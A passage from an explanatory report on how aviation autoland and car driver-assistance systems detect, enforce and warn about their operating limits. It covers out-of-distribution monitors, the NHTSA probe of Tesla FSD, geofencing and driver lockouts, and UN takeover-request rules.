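| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% |
| Strongest noise | 81.6% | 100% | 13.2% |

With the strongest noise, the model's error rate quadrupled, but the model-scope monitor rejected only slightly more images than before. This is probably because the monitor examines the runways the model has detected. If noise hides the runway, the model may detect nothing, leaving the monitor nothing to examine. The out-of-distribution monitor does not depend on the model, and it rejected all of these images.

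The out-of-distribution monitor did much worse with the medium frosted-glass blur. The model's error rate nearly doubled, but the share of images the monitor rejected rose by only 0.3 percentage points. This blur apparently hid details the model needed without changing the four measured properties very much. In the strongest fog, the monitor rejected almost every image, even though the model was right on 71% of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable if such conditions are rare. But at an airport with frequent fog, the landing system would be unavailable on many of the days when crews most wanted it.

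### What EASA asks for

EASA's guidance on machine learning in aircraft covers this kind of monitoring, but it is much less specific than EASA's autoland requirements. In a summary from September 2026, EASA asks for evidence, including robustness testing and performance monitoring, that a system "performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". Dario and colleagues name EASA among the authorities that stress the need for robust out-of-distribution monitoring.

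The manufacturer has to define the operating conditions at two levels: an operational domain for the whole system, and an ODD for the machine-learning component inside it. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, describes EASA's objectives as high-level and finds only limited guidance on moving from one level to the other. In the landing study, for example, "clear daylight" is a condition for the aircraft, and someone has to translate it into image properties, such as a range of brightness, before a monitor can check it. That step can go badly wrong, as in the frosted-glass results, where the images stayed mostly within the measured ranges while the model failed on far more of them.

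The guidance is also still developing. The Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates EASA's proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness to 10 November 2025. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), this was the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI, and the public had three months to comment. In June 2026, EASA followed it with a new version of its concept paper, which contains its more detailed guidance. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that this version extends to "Level 3" systems, which on EASA's scale means advanced automation and is unrelated to SAE's Level 3.

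### Why rare problems produce mostly false alarms

The landing model failed on one image in five. A system good enough to approve would fail far less often, which would make its monitor's alarms less reliable.

Suppose that conditions are outside a system's domain in 1% of operating hours. Its monitor raises an alarm in 95% of those hours, but also wrongly raises one in 1% of the remaining hours. In 10,000 hours:

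- Conditions are outside the domain for 100 hours. The monitor catches 95 of them and misses five.
- Conditions are inside the domain for 9,900 hours. The monitor raises a false alarm in 99 of them.

Of the 194 hours with an alarm, 99 are false, or about 51%. In general,

share of alarms that are true = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of hours outside the domain, *c* is the share of those hours that the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of the other hours in which it raises a false alarm. With *c* fixed at 95%, the results change like this:

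| Hours outside the domain | False-alarm rate in other hours | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 51% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 51% |

Catching more of the bad hours hardly improves these figures. If the monitor in the first row caught all 100 bad hours instead of 95, about half its alarms would still be false. To make most alarms true, the designer has to get the false-alarm rate well below the rate of real problems.

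The landing monitors were a long way from that. On undegraded images, the model-scope monitor caught about 20% of the model's errors and wrongly rejected about 8% of its correct answers. If a better model failed on only 1% of images and the monitor kept the same rates, only about one in 42 rejected answers would actually be wrong.

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring the monitor to reject several images in a row before it raises an alarm. If each correct image had an independent 8% chance of rejection, three rejections in a row would happen by chance about once in 2,000 sets of three. But successive images from a moving vehicle are nearly identical, so whatever caused the first false rejection will often cause the next two. Waiting for more images also delays a genuine alarm.

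The designer can reduce false alarms by making the threshold less sensitive, but the system will then miss more real problems. A false alarm usually does less harm than a missed problem, but after one, the driver may ignore the next alarm.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) detects degraded perception well enough. The versions under investigation are driver-assistance systems that rely entirely on cameras to detect the road and other traffic. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and then added software to detect when the cameras could no longer perceive well enough.

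NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed other crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

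Tesla began updating the degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's analysis concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the vehicles had had it at the time. In its summary opening the engineering analysis, NHTSA raises concerns about both the original and updated versions, and lists six more recent incidents to examine.

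Nine crashes are not enough to estimate how often the system fails. That would require knowing how far people drive with FSD in fog, dust and glare, and how often they crash without it in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but mileage by visibility would be more useful. The count may also be too low, because Tesla said gaps in its data prevented it from consistently identifying every relevant crash.

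#### From obscured view to disengagement

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It asks how much time passes between something first obscuring the view, the system recognising the problem, deciding whether to stay engaged, alerting the driver, and disengaging. It also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers before it hands control to the driver.

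A delay early in this chain leaves less distance for everything that follows. Suppose a car is travelling at a steady 100 km/h when dust obscures its view, 200 metres before a stationary lorry. With invented times, the distance left after each step might be:

| Step | Time taken | Distance left if recognition takes 2 s | Distance left if recognition takes 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust obscures the view | – | 200 m | 200 m |
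| System recognises the problem | 2 s or 5 s | 144 m | 61 m |
| System decides to disengage | 0.3 s | 136 m | 53 m |
| System alerts the driver | 0.2 s | 131 m | 47 m |
| System disengages | 2 s | 75 m | The car has hit the lorry |

Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 55 metres to stop. If recognition takes two seconds, the driver has about 2.7 seconds after the alert to start braking. If it takes five seconds, the alert comes too late even for a driver who brakes instantly. A louder or clearer alert would not help in that case, because the delay comes before the alert.

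NHTSA separately asks which conditions the system cannot recognise. The system would give no alert in those conditions, so the driver would have to notice the problem unaided.

Several of NHTSA's requests concern how thresholds were chosen for two pieces of software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The agency wants the cut-off points, the counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses, and the number of training examples that contained fog, glare or dust. These requests suggest that both are trained classifiers, which can have gaps in their training data just as the driving software can.

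NHTSA also asks about every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections of poor visibility, or the unnecessary braking they caused, and whether any of these updates led to more missed detections. It asks about a 2024 update in which Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

One of Tesla's earlier submissions was an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone, and has asked for the tests, emails and meeting notes behind it. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) connects the request directly to Tesla's decision to remove radar. The title alone doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers tested or concluded.

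#### Tesla's position

In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that a breakthrough it called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software works from the camera sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. This could recover details that ordinary image processing discards, but not details lost where the sun has completely saturated the sensor. It would also help less with fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

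In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed this capability or which vehicles had it. In July it asked for the test results and for Tesla's assessment of whether photon-counting would have improved detection in each crash.

Tesla has also claimed publicly that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". But Tesla states in a footnote on its website that the driver must actively supervise the system and that it does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether such claims imply that the system can do more than it actually can.

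Outsiders can check little of Tesla's evidence. In its March letter *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of its data on eight incidents confidential.

NHTSA has not concluded that FSD has a safety defect. Its investigation is an engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall. Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon-counting, the "Radar Saves Us" document and the updates to reduce false detections. As far as public records show, NHTSA had neither closed the case nor requested a recall by early December.

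## Blocking engagement and use outside the limits

Manufacturers have to decide whether a system should only inform the person in charge when conditions exceed its limits, or should be blocked from running. Airliner crews mostly decide for themselves whether to use the system, while automated driving systems in cars must stay off outside their operational design domain (ODD). Driver assistance falls between the two, and US investigators and Tesla have disagreed since 2017 about which approach it should follow.

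### Five kinds of control

| Control | Effect | Information the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| Line in the manual | The user can read the limit | None |
| Message at activation | The user gets a reminder each time | That someone has switched the system on |
| Speed or feature restriction | The system runs more slowly or does less | The condition behind the restriction, such as the speed limit |
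| Engagement block | The system stays off | Every condition that the block enforces |
| Lockout after misuse | The system becomes unavailable for the rest of the drive or longer | How the person has behaved over time |

A manual or message requires almost no data about current conditions, so a faulty sensor cannot disable it. But it works only if people read, remember and follow it. Stronger controls rely less on cooperation and more on measurement, so an engagement block can be no more reliable than the sensor or map it uses.

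UNECE lets a driver-assistance feature become active if it "has not detected to be outside of its system boundaries", so fog that the system fails to detect does not prevent activation. The driver must also be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must be able to monitor the driver's engagement. Level 3 and Level 4 features, by contrast, stay off until all their required conditions are met.

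### Why airliners leave the wind limit to the crew

Airliners do not appear to block automatic landings when the crosswind is too strong. Norden tells crews to take the manual's autoland limits into account and does not mention the aircraft checking the wind. In the tests van Es described, a Boeing 767-400 with a 25-knot limit landed automatically in 40 knots. An active block at 25 knots would have prevented that automatic landing.

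The aircraft does check its equipment and guidance. Norden describes an airline that recorded 725 automatic landings over three years and counted only five as unsuccessful. In one type of case, the aircraft's landing capability dropped from "CAT III DUAL" to "CAT III SINGLE" at 500 feet, meaning it had lost some redundancy. The red warning at Singapore came on because the localiser deviation had become too large. A crosswind would trigger that warning only after pushing the aircraft off the beam.

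Norden does not explain why the wind limit is left to crews, but there are good reasons. No single wind figure is reliable enough to use for enforcing the limit. At JFK, some of the crosswinds calculated from the reports were above the limit and others were below it. The right limit can also depend on whether the crew can see the runway.

A block could also remove the safest option in an emergency. Norden recommends considering autoland when one pilot is incapacitated, and notes that Airbus has demonstrated autoland well above the normal maximum landing weight. If the software enforced that weight limit, a crew returning with full tanks after an emergency could not use autoland.

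Airlines restrict crews' use of autoland to a written list of approved runways. They draw up the list after checking the limits and, for basic runways, the quality of the radio beam and the shape of the ground. Nothing in Norden's account suggests that the aircraft enforces the list.

### Confining a system to mapped places

Location is one of the easier limits to enforce, because a system can determine it with a satellite receiver and a map. A Level 3 motorway feature such as Mercedes' Drive Pilot checks location along with many other conditions.

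Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, has two modes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, examined them after two fatal crashes in 2024. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) gives these differences for the cars involved:

| | Hands-free mode | Hands-required mode |
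|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped motorways that Ford has approved | No restriction by road type |
| Maximum cruise speed | 80 mph (129 km/h) | 113 mph (182 km/h) |
| Checks on the driver | Direction of gaze | Direction of gaze and force on the steering wheel |

The NTSB considers the map restriction beneficial because it does not rely on drivers' compliance. But when a driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car keeps assisting and switches to hands-required mode, which has a much higher speed limit. The NTSB calls 113 mph "clearly excessive".

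Both crashes happened at night on approved roads, when Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles in their lanes. The cars were travelling at 74.7 mph in San Antonio and 72.4 mph in Philadelphia. Ford designed its cruise control not to slow for vehicles it had never detected moving when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because it wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. Automatic emergency braking could still act, but Ford did not expect it to recognise a stationary car reliably in such conditions. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel between 65 and 80 mph, even though the cruise control would not brake for a stopped car it had never detected moving. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph threshold.

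The geofence worked as Ford intended in both cases. It limited hands-free driving to certain roads, but the relevant weakness was in handling stationary traffic at high speed. Ford could also have capped hands-free driving at 65 mph, although the cruise control might still have failed to recognise the stopped cars.

Drones need a geofence with a margin because they cannot stop instantly. Suppose a drone flies at 15 m/s towards the edge of its permitted area, reacts after one second and brakes at 3 m/s². It travels 52.5 metres before stopping. If its position estimate may be off by 5 metres, it has to start reacting about 58 metres inside the boundary, and earlier in a tailwind.

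For years DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, used geofencing software to keep its drones out of sensitive areas, such as those around major airports, unless the user got permission to unlock the area. In January 2025 it replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, after a similar change in the European Union. DJI argued that the operator bears final responsibility, that the FAA had never required geofencing, and that unlocking requests had delayed legitimate flights, including those of emergency services. A restriction applied in error now disrupts a legitimate flight less, but the software no longer stops a pilot who is careless or misunderstands the warning.

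### The dispute over Tesla's Autopilot

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S using the Autopilot driver-assistance system was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) when it hit a lorry turning across its path, killing the Tesla's driver. The road had four lanes and a grassy median, but also junctions and private driveways. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autopilot on highways and limited-access roads, but the NTSB found "no hard constraint concerning road classification" in the software. According to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017), the car allowed automated steering at up to 90 mph despite the warnings.

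The driver had up to 10.4 seconds to see the lorry. KQED reports that his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37.5 minutes that cruise control and lane-keeping were in use.

The two US agencies, NHTSA and the NTSB, drew different conclusions. In January 2017 NHTSA, which can order recalls, closed its investigation after finding no defect and no incident in which the systems had failed to perform as designed. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, also said the system had worked as designed, but he considered the design inadequate. He said Tesla let the driver use Autopilot "outside of the environment for which it was designed" (Fortune, 2017).

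In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers add safeguards to stop driver assistance from operating in conditions it was not designed for. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* also lists a recommendation that the federal government verify these safeguards. Sumwalt suggested that manufacturers could use GPS maps to create them.

Tesla changed Autopilot after the Williston crash but did not confine it to limited-access roads. According to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*, the updated system warned drivers sooner when their hands were off the wheel, and the type of road affected the timing of the warnings.

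On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit another crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The road again had cross traffic, and the driver had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the crash. Tesla told investigators that operational design domain limits did not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. The NTSB rejected this argument and listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot among the contributing causes, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check such restrictions.

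Tesla is right that the driver is responsible for driving, but a restriction can still be useful. Even when a driver is at fault for using Autopilot on an unsuitable road, Tesla may have had an inexpensive way to prevent it.

A better objection is that road type is a poor guide to what the system can handle. In March 2018 a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, steered into a damaged crash barrier where two motorway lanes divided, killing its driver, who had been playing a game on his phone. The road was a motorway, so a block based on road type would have left Autopilot available. Such a block would also have allowed the automation in a 2018 collision with a fire engine in Culver City, California, and in both Ford crashes. It would have kept the automation off in only two of these six crashes. It would also do nothing about glare or fog on a permitted motorway, the subject of NHTSA's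 investigation of Full Self-Driving. These cases support a road restriction as one safeguard among several, but they are too few to show how many crashes it would prevent overall.

#### The 2023 recall

NHTSA opened a new investigation in 2021 after a series of Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. NHTSA concluded that the drivers had not been sufficiently engaged.

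Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled about two million cars in December 2023, using a remote software update. The update made some alerts more prominent and added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering or used it away from controlled-access highways, though drivers could still use it there. The updated software could also suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to supervise it.

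In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a review (RQ24009) of whether the recall had worked. It had found 20 crashes involving updated cars, and its own early tests had raised concerns. The crash count can't show whether the update helped unless we also know how far people drove with Autopilot before and after it. NHTSA was also concerned that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. The people most likely to misuse the system could therefore avoid that part.

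### Comma.ai's add-on device

Comma.ai sells a device that owners attach to the windscreen to add driver assistance to their car. TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reports that it works with more than 350 models from 27 manufacturers. The device runs openpilot, open-source software that steers or controls speed through the car's own electronic network. If the carmaker restricts its own assistance feature to certain roads, that restriction may therefore have no effect on openpilot.

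NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE26007) of comma.ai's openpilot on 21 September 2026. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the evaluation covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles, which killed three people and injured 11. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was "on or engaged" in several of the crashes, but that wording leaves open whether openpilot was controlling each car.

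According to *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, drivers can use openpilot on any road and set its speed as high as 90 mph, although comma.ai acknowledges on its website that the system performs less well with stationary vehicles. The device does use a camera to monitor the driver, as IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) reports.

Open-source software makes these safeguards easier to remove. In February 2026 in Louisiana, a Toyota RAV4 running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers, hit an unoccupied police car that had its warning lights on. Two rear passengers in the Toyota died. 快科技 reports that such versions bypass some of the official safety restrictions, but this does not establish that a missing restriction caused the crash. UNECE requires manufacturers of approved driver-assistance systems to take effective measures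 against unauthorised modification. A company that publishes its code for others to change would find this requirement hard to meet unless its device accepted only approved software.

### Monitoring and locking out the driver

A map cannot show whether the driver is watching the road. Older systems inferred this from small forces on the steering wheel, which a driver could imitate by attaching a weight to it. Newer ones use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head.

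The San Antonio crash exposed a weakness in how Ford used its camera. The system gave an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away. In the last five seconds before impact, the driver's gaze moved as follows:

| Direction of gaze | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for one second in total while the car travelled about 167 metres. Each glance reset the timer, so no alert sounded in that time. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

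Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, has a stricter test, which counts a driver as distracted after a total of ten seconds looking away within 30 seconds. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver would probably have failed this test. UNECE's minimum for counting a driver as attentive again is only 200 milliseconds, which even his shortest glance at the road just reached, but it also requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short glances.

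The driver in Philadelphia was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators recreated her position in a similar car and asked a test driver to look directly at a phone there. The system consistently recorded the test driver as looking through the windscreen, because the camera could not see the phone.

#### Ratings and studies

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its first ratings of driver-assistance safeguards in March 2024. It rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. To earn a good rating, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its alerts quickly, and slow the car if the driver does not respond. The system must then stay off for the rest of the drive, and it must not work when the seat belt is unfastened or automatic emergency braking is switched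 off. The ratings assess design features, not how many crashes those features prevent.

In an IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot and received an initial hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. About half of these warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough. Frequent warnings are therefore weak evidence of frequent misuse. They may also teach drivers to nudge the wheel without paying more attention to the road.

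IIHS also surveyed about 600 owners of three makes of car. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, and was highest among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, which works only on mapped roads and monitors the driver with a camera. The owners chose their own cars, so the survey cannot show that these safeguards caused the overconfidence. But a system that works well wherever it is available may encourage drivers to trust it too much.

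#### How many warnings before a lockout

UNECE sets a low minimum for lockouts. If the driver looks away continuously, the car must issue a first request to look back at the road within five seconds and a stronger one within three more, then begin to stop itself within another ten. A lockout is compulsory only if this happens more than once in a drive. A driver could therefore ignore the road for up to 18 seconds twice before a lockout became compulsory, and restarting the car could clear it.

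Acting after a single incident would lock out many careful drivers. Suppose a monitor wrongly records misuse once in 200 hours on average, and a driver uses the system for 300 hours a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false record in a year is 78%, but the chance of five or more is only about 2%. Locking drivers out after five records would still wrongly exclude roughly 19,000 in a million each year. The real number is probably higher, because a camera that misreads a driver's sunglasses once will probably do so again.

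### When a block does harm

The harm from a false refusal depends on who can do the job instead. If driver assistance does not switch on, the driver continues to drive. IIHS found that Nissan and BMW models with Level 2 assistance had no lower crash rates than the same or similar vehicles with only crash-avoidance features. The study covered models from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better, and it compared cars by equipment, not by whether the system was on. But it suggests that drivers lose little safety when a block keeps Level 2 off, provided that crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking stay on. In the Ford cars, however, drivers could switch off emergency braking while BlueCruise continued to steer. The NTSB has asked Ford to change this in new vehicles.

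Frequent false refusals can also lead people to bypass the block by weighting the steering wheel or installing modified software. A manufacturer that tightens a block therefore has to check how users respond. Blocking hands-free mode on a road does not help much if drivers use hands-required mode there at a higher speed.

Withdrawing assistance during a drive is more dangerous than refusing to engage it beforehand. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h through a bend with a radius of 400 metres, with 0.8 metres between its wheels and each lane marking. If the system stops steering and the wheels straighten, the car drifts outwards by *v*²*t*²/2*R*, or about 0.96*t*² metres after *t* seconds. It reaches the outer lane marking in 0.9 seconds, which may be too soon for a driver whose hands are off the wheel to take over.

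UNECE therefore treats leaving the limits differently from starting outside them. A driver-assistance system that detects it has left its limits must end its assistance in a controllable way. If a front tyre starts to cross a lane marking without any steering by the driver, the system must keep assisting as far as it can. A manufacturer may let the system stay active beyond some limits if the manufacturer explains how this remains safe.

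The case for allowing use outside the limits is strongest for an emergency landing function, because blocking it would leave nobody able to land the aircraft. A healthy crew should still not practice an autoland in a crosswind that the emergency function would have to land in, because they can land by hand or fly elsewhere.

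## Warning the operator in time to act

A system that reaches its limits while running must warn the person who has to take over before it switches off, because that person may not be ready. A complete warning covers five things: that a limit is near or already crossed, which limit it is, what the system will keep doing, what the person must do, and by when. In a car approaching fog, the warning might read: "Fog ahead. Slowing to 80 km/h. Take the wheel within 10 seconds."

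Real signals usually leave some of this out. That matters more in a car than in an airliner, because a driver may be seeing the signal for the first time, while an airline crew has learned what each light means and practised the response.

### Signals in the cockpit

On an Airbus, a strip at the top of each pilot's main screen shows which autopilot modes are active and which level of automatic landing the aircraft can make. "CAT III DUAL" means the system can still complete the landing after a failure. If the display drops to "CAT III SINGLE", the crew may need a higher decision height or better visibility to continue.

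The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems* ranks alerts by how quickly the crew must respond:

| Alert | Response | Example during an automatic landing |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Act immediately | The aircraft loses its landing system |
| Caution | Notice immediately, act soon | A failure removes the system's redundancy |
| Advisory | Be aware | The aircraft reaches its decision height |

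A warning must come without delay and differ from every other warning in the cockpit. It must be loud enough for both pilots to hear over the worst expected noise, but not so loud that they cannot talk to each other. The FAA also wants irrelevant faults kept out of the top two alert levels, warnings and cautions. For example, if a receiver that the aircraft is not using for the approach fails, the crew should be able to find that out, but neither alert should sound.

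Whether a system should alert the crew to a failure can depend on the aircraft's height. Above the alert height, a failure that removes redundancy triggers a caution, and the crew abandons the approach. Below it, the FAA requires the system to suppress that caution, though the crew still gets a warning if the whole system fails. If redundancy is lost at 200 feet, about 16 seconds before touchdown, and the remaining equipment fails on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails before touchdown is about 1 in 2 million. A go-around from that height has risks too, including accidental contact with the runway, so an accurate caution could lead the crew to make the more dangerous choice.

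The red AUTO LAND light is a warning of this urgent kind. In the Singapore case, it came on at about 200 feet and stayed on for three seconds. Norden reports that the localiser signal had become unreliable at 300 feet, eight or nine seconds earlier at a typical rate of descent.

The FAA does not require an alert for straying too far from the beam, but it accepts systems that meet EASA's criteria for one. Under those criteria, the alert must come within a second of the aircraft passing the deviation threshold. It must work at least from 300 feet down to 50, although the glide slope alert may stop at 100. Designers must set the threshold so that a pilot of ordinary skill can still land safely from that position with the view they are likely to have.

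Most of these signals indicate the health of the equipment or the aircraft's position relative to the beam, not whether the weather is within limits. The FAA asks for alerts about any "malfunction or condition" that would endanger the landing, which could include wind, but the alerts it describes cover failures, lost guidance and excessive deviation. Norden mentions no warning before touchdown in the JFK landing near the crosswind limit. In another of his cases, at Taipei, an aircraft touched down correctly, then veered left and right along the runway because of a disturbed localiser signal. The crew disconnected the autopilot and steered by hand.

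The capability display also doesn't account for the quality of the runway's signal. Norden allows crews to land automatically on a basic runway if the display shows at least CAT II, but tells them to expect fluctuations in the beam. The display can show full capability on such a runway because it shows what the aircraft could do with a good signal.

A crosswind advisory would be easier to justify than a block on engagement, which manufacturers appear to have avoided. If the software calculated the crosswind from the tower's latest report and was wrong by 3 knots, a block might prevent a safe landing, while an advisory would only prompt the crew to check. At 1,000 feet, they would have almost a minute and a half to check.

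### The takeover request on the road

Level 3 motorway features use a takeover request. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, sets fixed times for this request.

| Time after the request begins | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a visual signal, add a sound or vibration, and suspend films and other activities on its own screens |
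| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the request, with vibration or another signal the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin to stop by itself if the driver has not responded |

The car keeps driving during this phase. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because traffic blocks the road. After a severe failure, however, the car may begin its stopping manoeuvre immediately.

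The ten seconds serve as advance notice of a limit when the event is planned, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, but not in general. For a planned event, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car covers 300 metres in ten seconds and needs another 113 to stop at 4 m/s², so the request has to begin about 413 metres before the exit.

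For an unplanned event, the car only has to make the request "upon detection". The United Nations' examples include road works, missing lane markings, a load falling from a lorry, and bad weather. A car that detects fog just as visibility falls below its limit may therefore travel the same 413 metres *beyond* the limit before it stops. The manufacturer has to show that the car can do this safely, or set the written limit well within the conditions the car can handle.

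The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It must request a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls. If it has not confirmed at least two of these in the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver and, within another 15 seconds, requests a takeover. A driver who falls asleep could therefore go unnoticed for up to 30 seconds, and an unplanned event might require them to take over during that time.

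The driver can end the request to take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is enough only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Once the automation is off, the car must not switch by itself to another function that keeps steering or controlling speed, because a driver who had just taken over might not realise how much the car was still doing.

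Measured against the five parts of a complete warning, the aircraft and road signals leave different gaps:

| | Airbus landing capability | Red AUTO LAND light | Takeover request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | Lost capability | Unsafe guidance | Reason optional |
| What the system will do | Level of landing still available | Not shown | Keeps driving for now |
| What the person must do | Known from training | Known from training | Picture of hands on a wheel |
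| By when | Depends on height | Immediately | No countdown required |

A request to take over may show the driver only a picture of hands on a wheel, without giving the reason. This omission is surprising because the United Nations requires the car's data recorder to store whether a planned event, an unplanned event or a failure caused the request. Knowing the specific reason would help the driver respond, for example by looking for brake lights ahead in fog or concentrating on steering when lane markings are missing.

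### Handing control to a driver who is not ready

The UN texts adopted in June 2026 take a different approach. Sidley notes that the draft Global Technical Regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements, so manufacturers have to justify their own timing. The accompanying guidance calls for continuous information about taking over, which the car could provide through ambient lighting, symbols or a change in the dashboard's colour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary.

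If an automated driving system completes a handover when the driver isn't ready, the car could be left with nobody driving it. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to prevent this (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If the driver is not "suitably engaged" when the available time runs out, the system would have to end the handover and fall back to a mitigated risk condition, the UN texts' term for the safe state a system tries to reach when it cannot continue. If there was too little time for a handover, the system would have to fall back to that condition without attempting one.

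Control would also pass gradually, with the system reducing its steering and braking as the driver took over. It could increase them again if the car began to behave unsafely. If the driver asked to take over but did not follow through, the system could resume driving as before. It would have to tell the driver promptly that the handover had ended, and why.

"Suitably engaged" is difficult to define. Under the June wording, the driver must touch the steering wheel and look at "the driving task relevant area". The guidance divides that area into zones, including the windscreen, the mirrors and the instrument display, and allows that one zone may sometimes be enough. The October proposal would let the system consider several areas. Instead of touching the wheel, the driver would have to be positioned to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the transfer. The response requirement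 is the most useful addition, because a driver absorbed in a phone is less likely to steer correctly through a bend, even if a camera mistakes the phone for the road, as the Ford camera in Philadelphia could when a phone was at the top of the wheel.

The argument against such checks is that they could block a driver who has noticed a danger the system missed. If a camera misreads the driver's sunglasses and the car doesn't hand over control, the only person who could help is unable to act. The proposals still require the system to respond when a driver asks for control, but making it harder to take control by mistake may also delay a driver who needs it urgently. The proposals are for the next phase of the UN's work, and the June wording stands for now.

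### The time budget

The notice a driver can get depends on how far ahead the system detects the problem:

time available = distance at which the system detects the problem / speed

At 30 m/s, a ten-second warning requires the system to anticipate a hazard 300 metres ahead. If fog limits visibility to 100 metres, a stationary lorry comes into view only 3.3 seconds before the car reaches it. Braking to a stop at 5 m/s² takes 90 metres, so the driver would have to start braking within a third of a second to avoid a collision.

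Better sensors do not necessarily solve this. The United Nations sets minimum detection ranges for Level 3 motorway features, which fall well short of ten seconds at every speed:

| Maximum speed | Minimum detection range | Time to cover that range | Distance travelled in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 2.8 s | 167 m |
| 90 km/h | 75 m | 3.0 s | 250 m |
| 110 km/h | 110 m | 3.6 s | 306 m |
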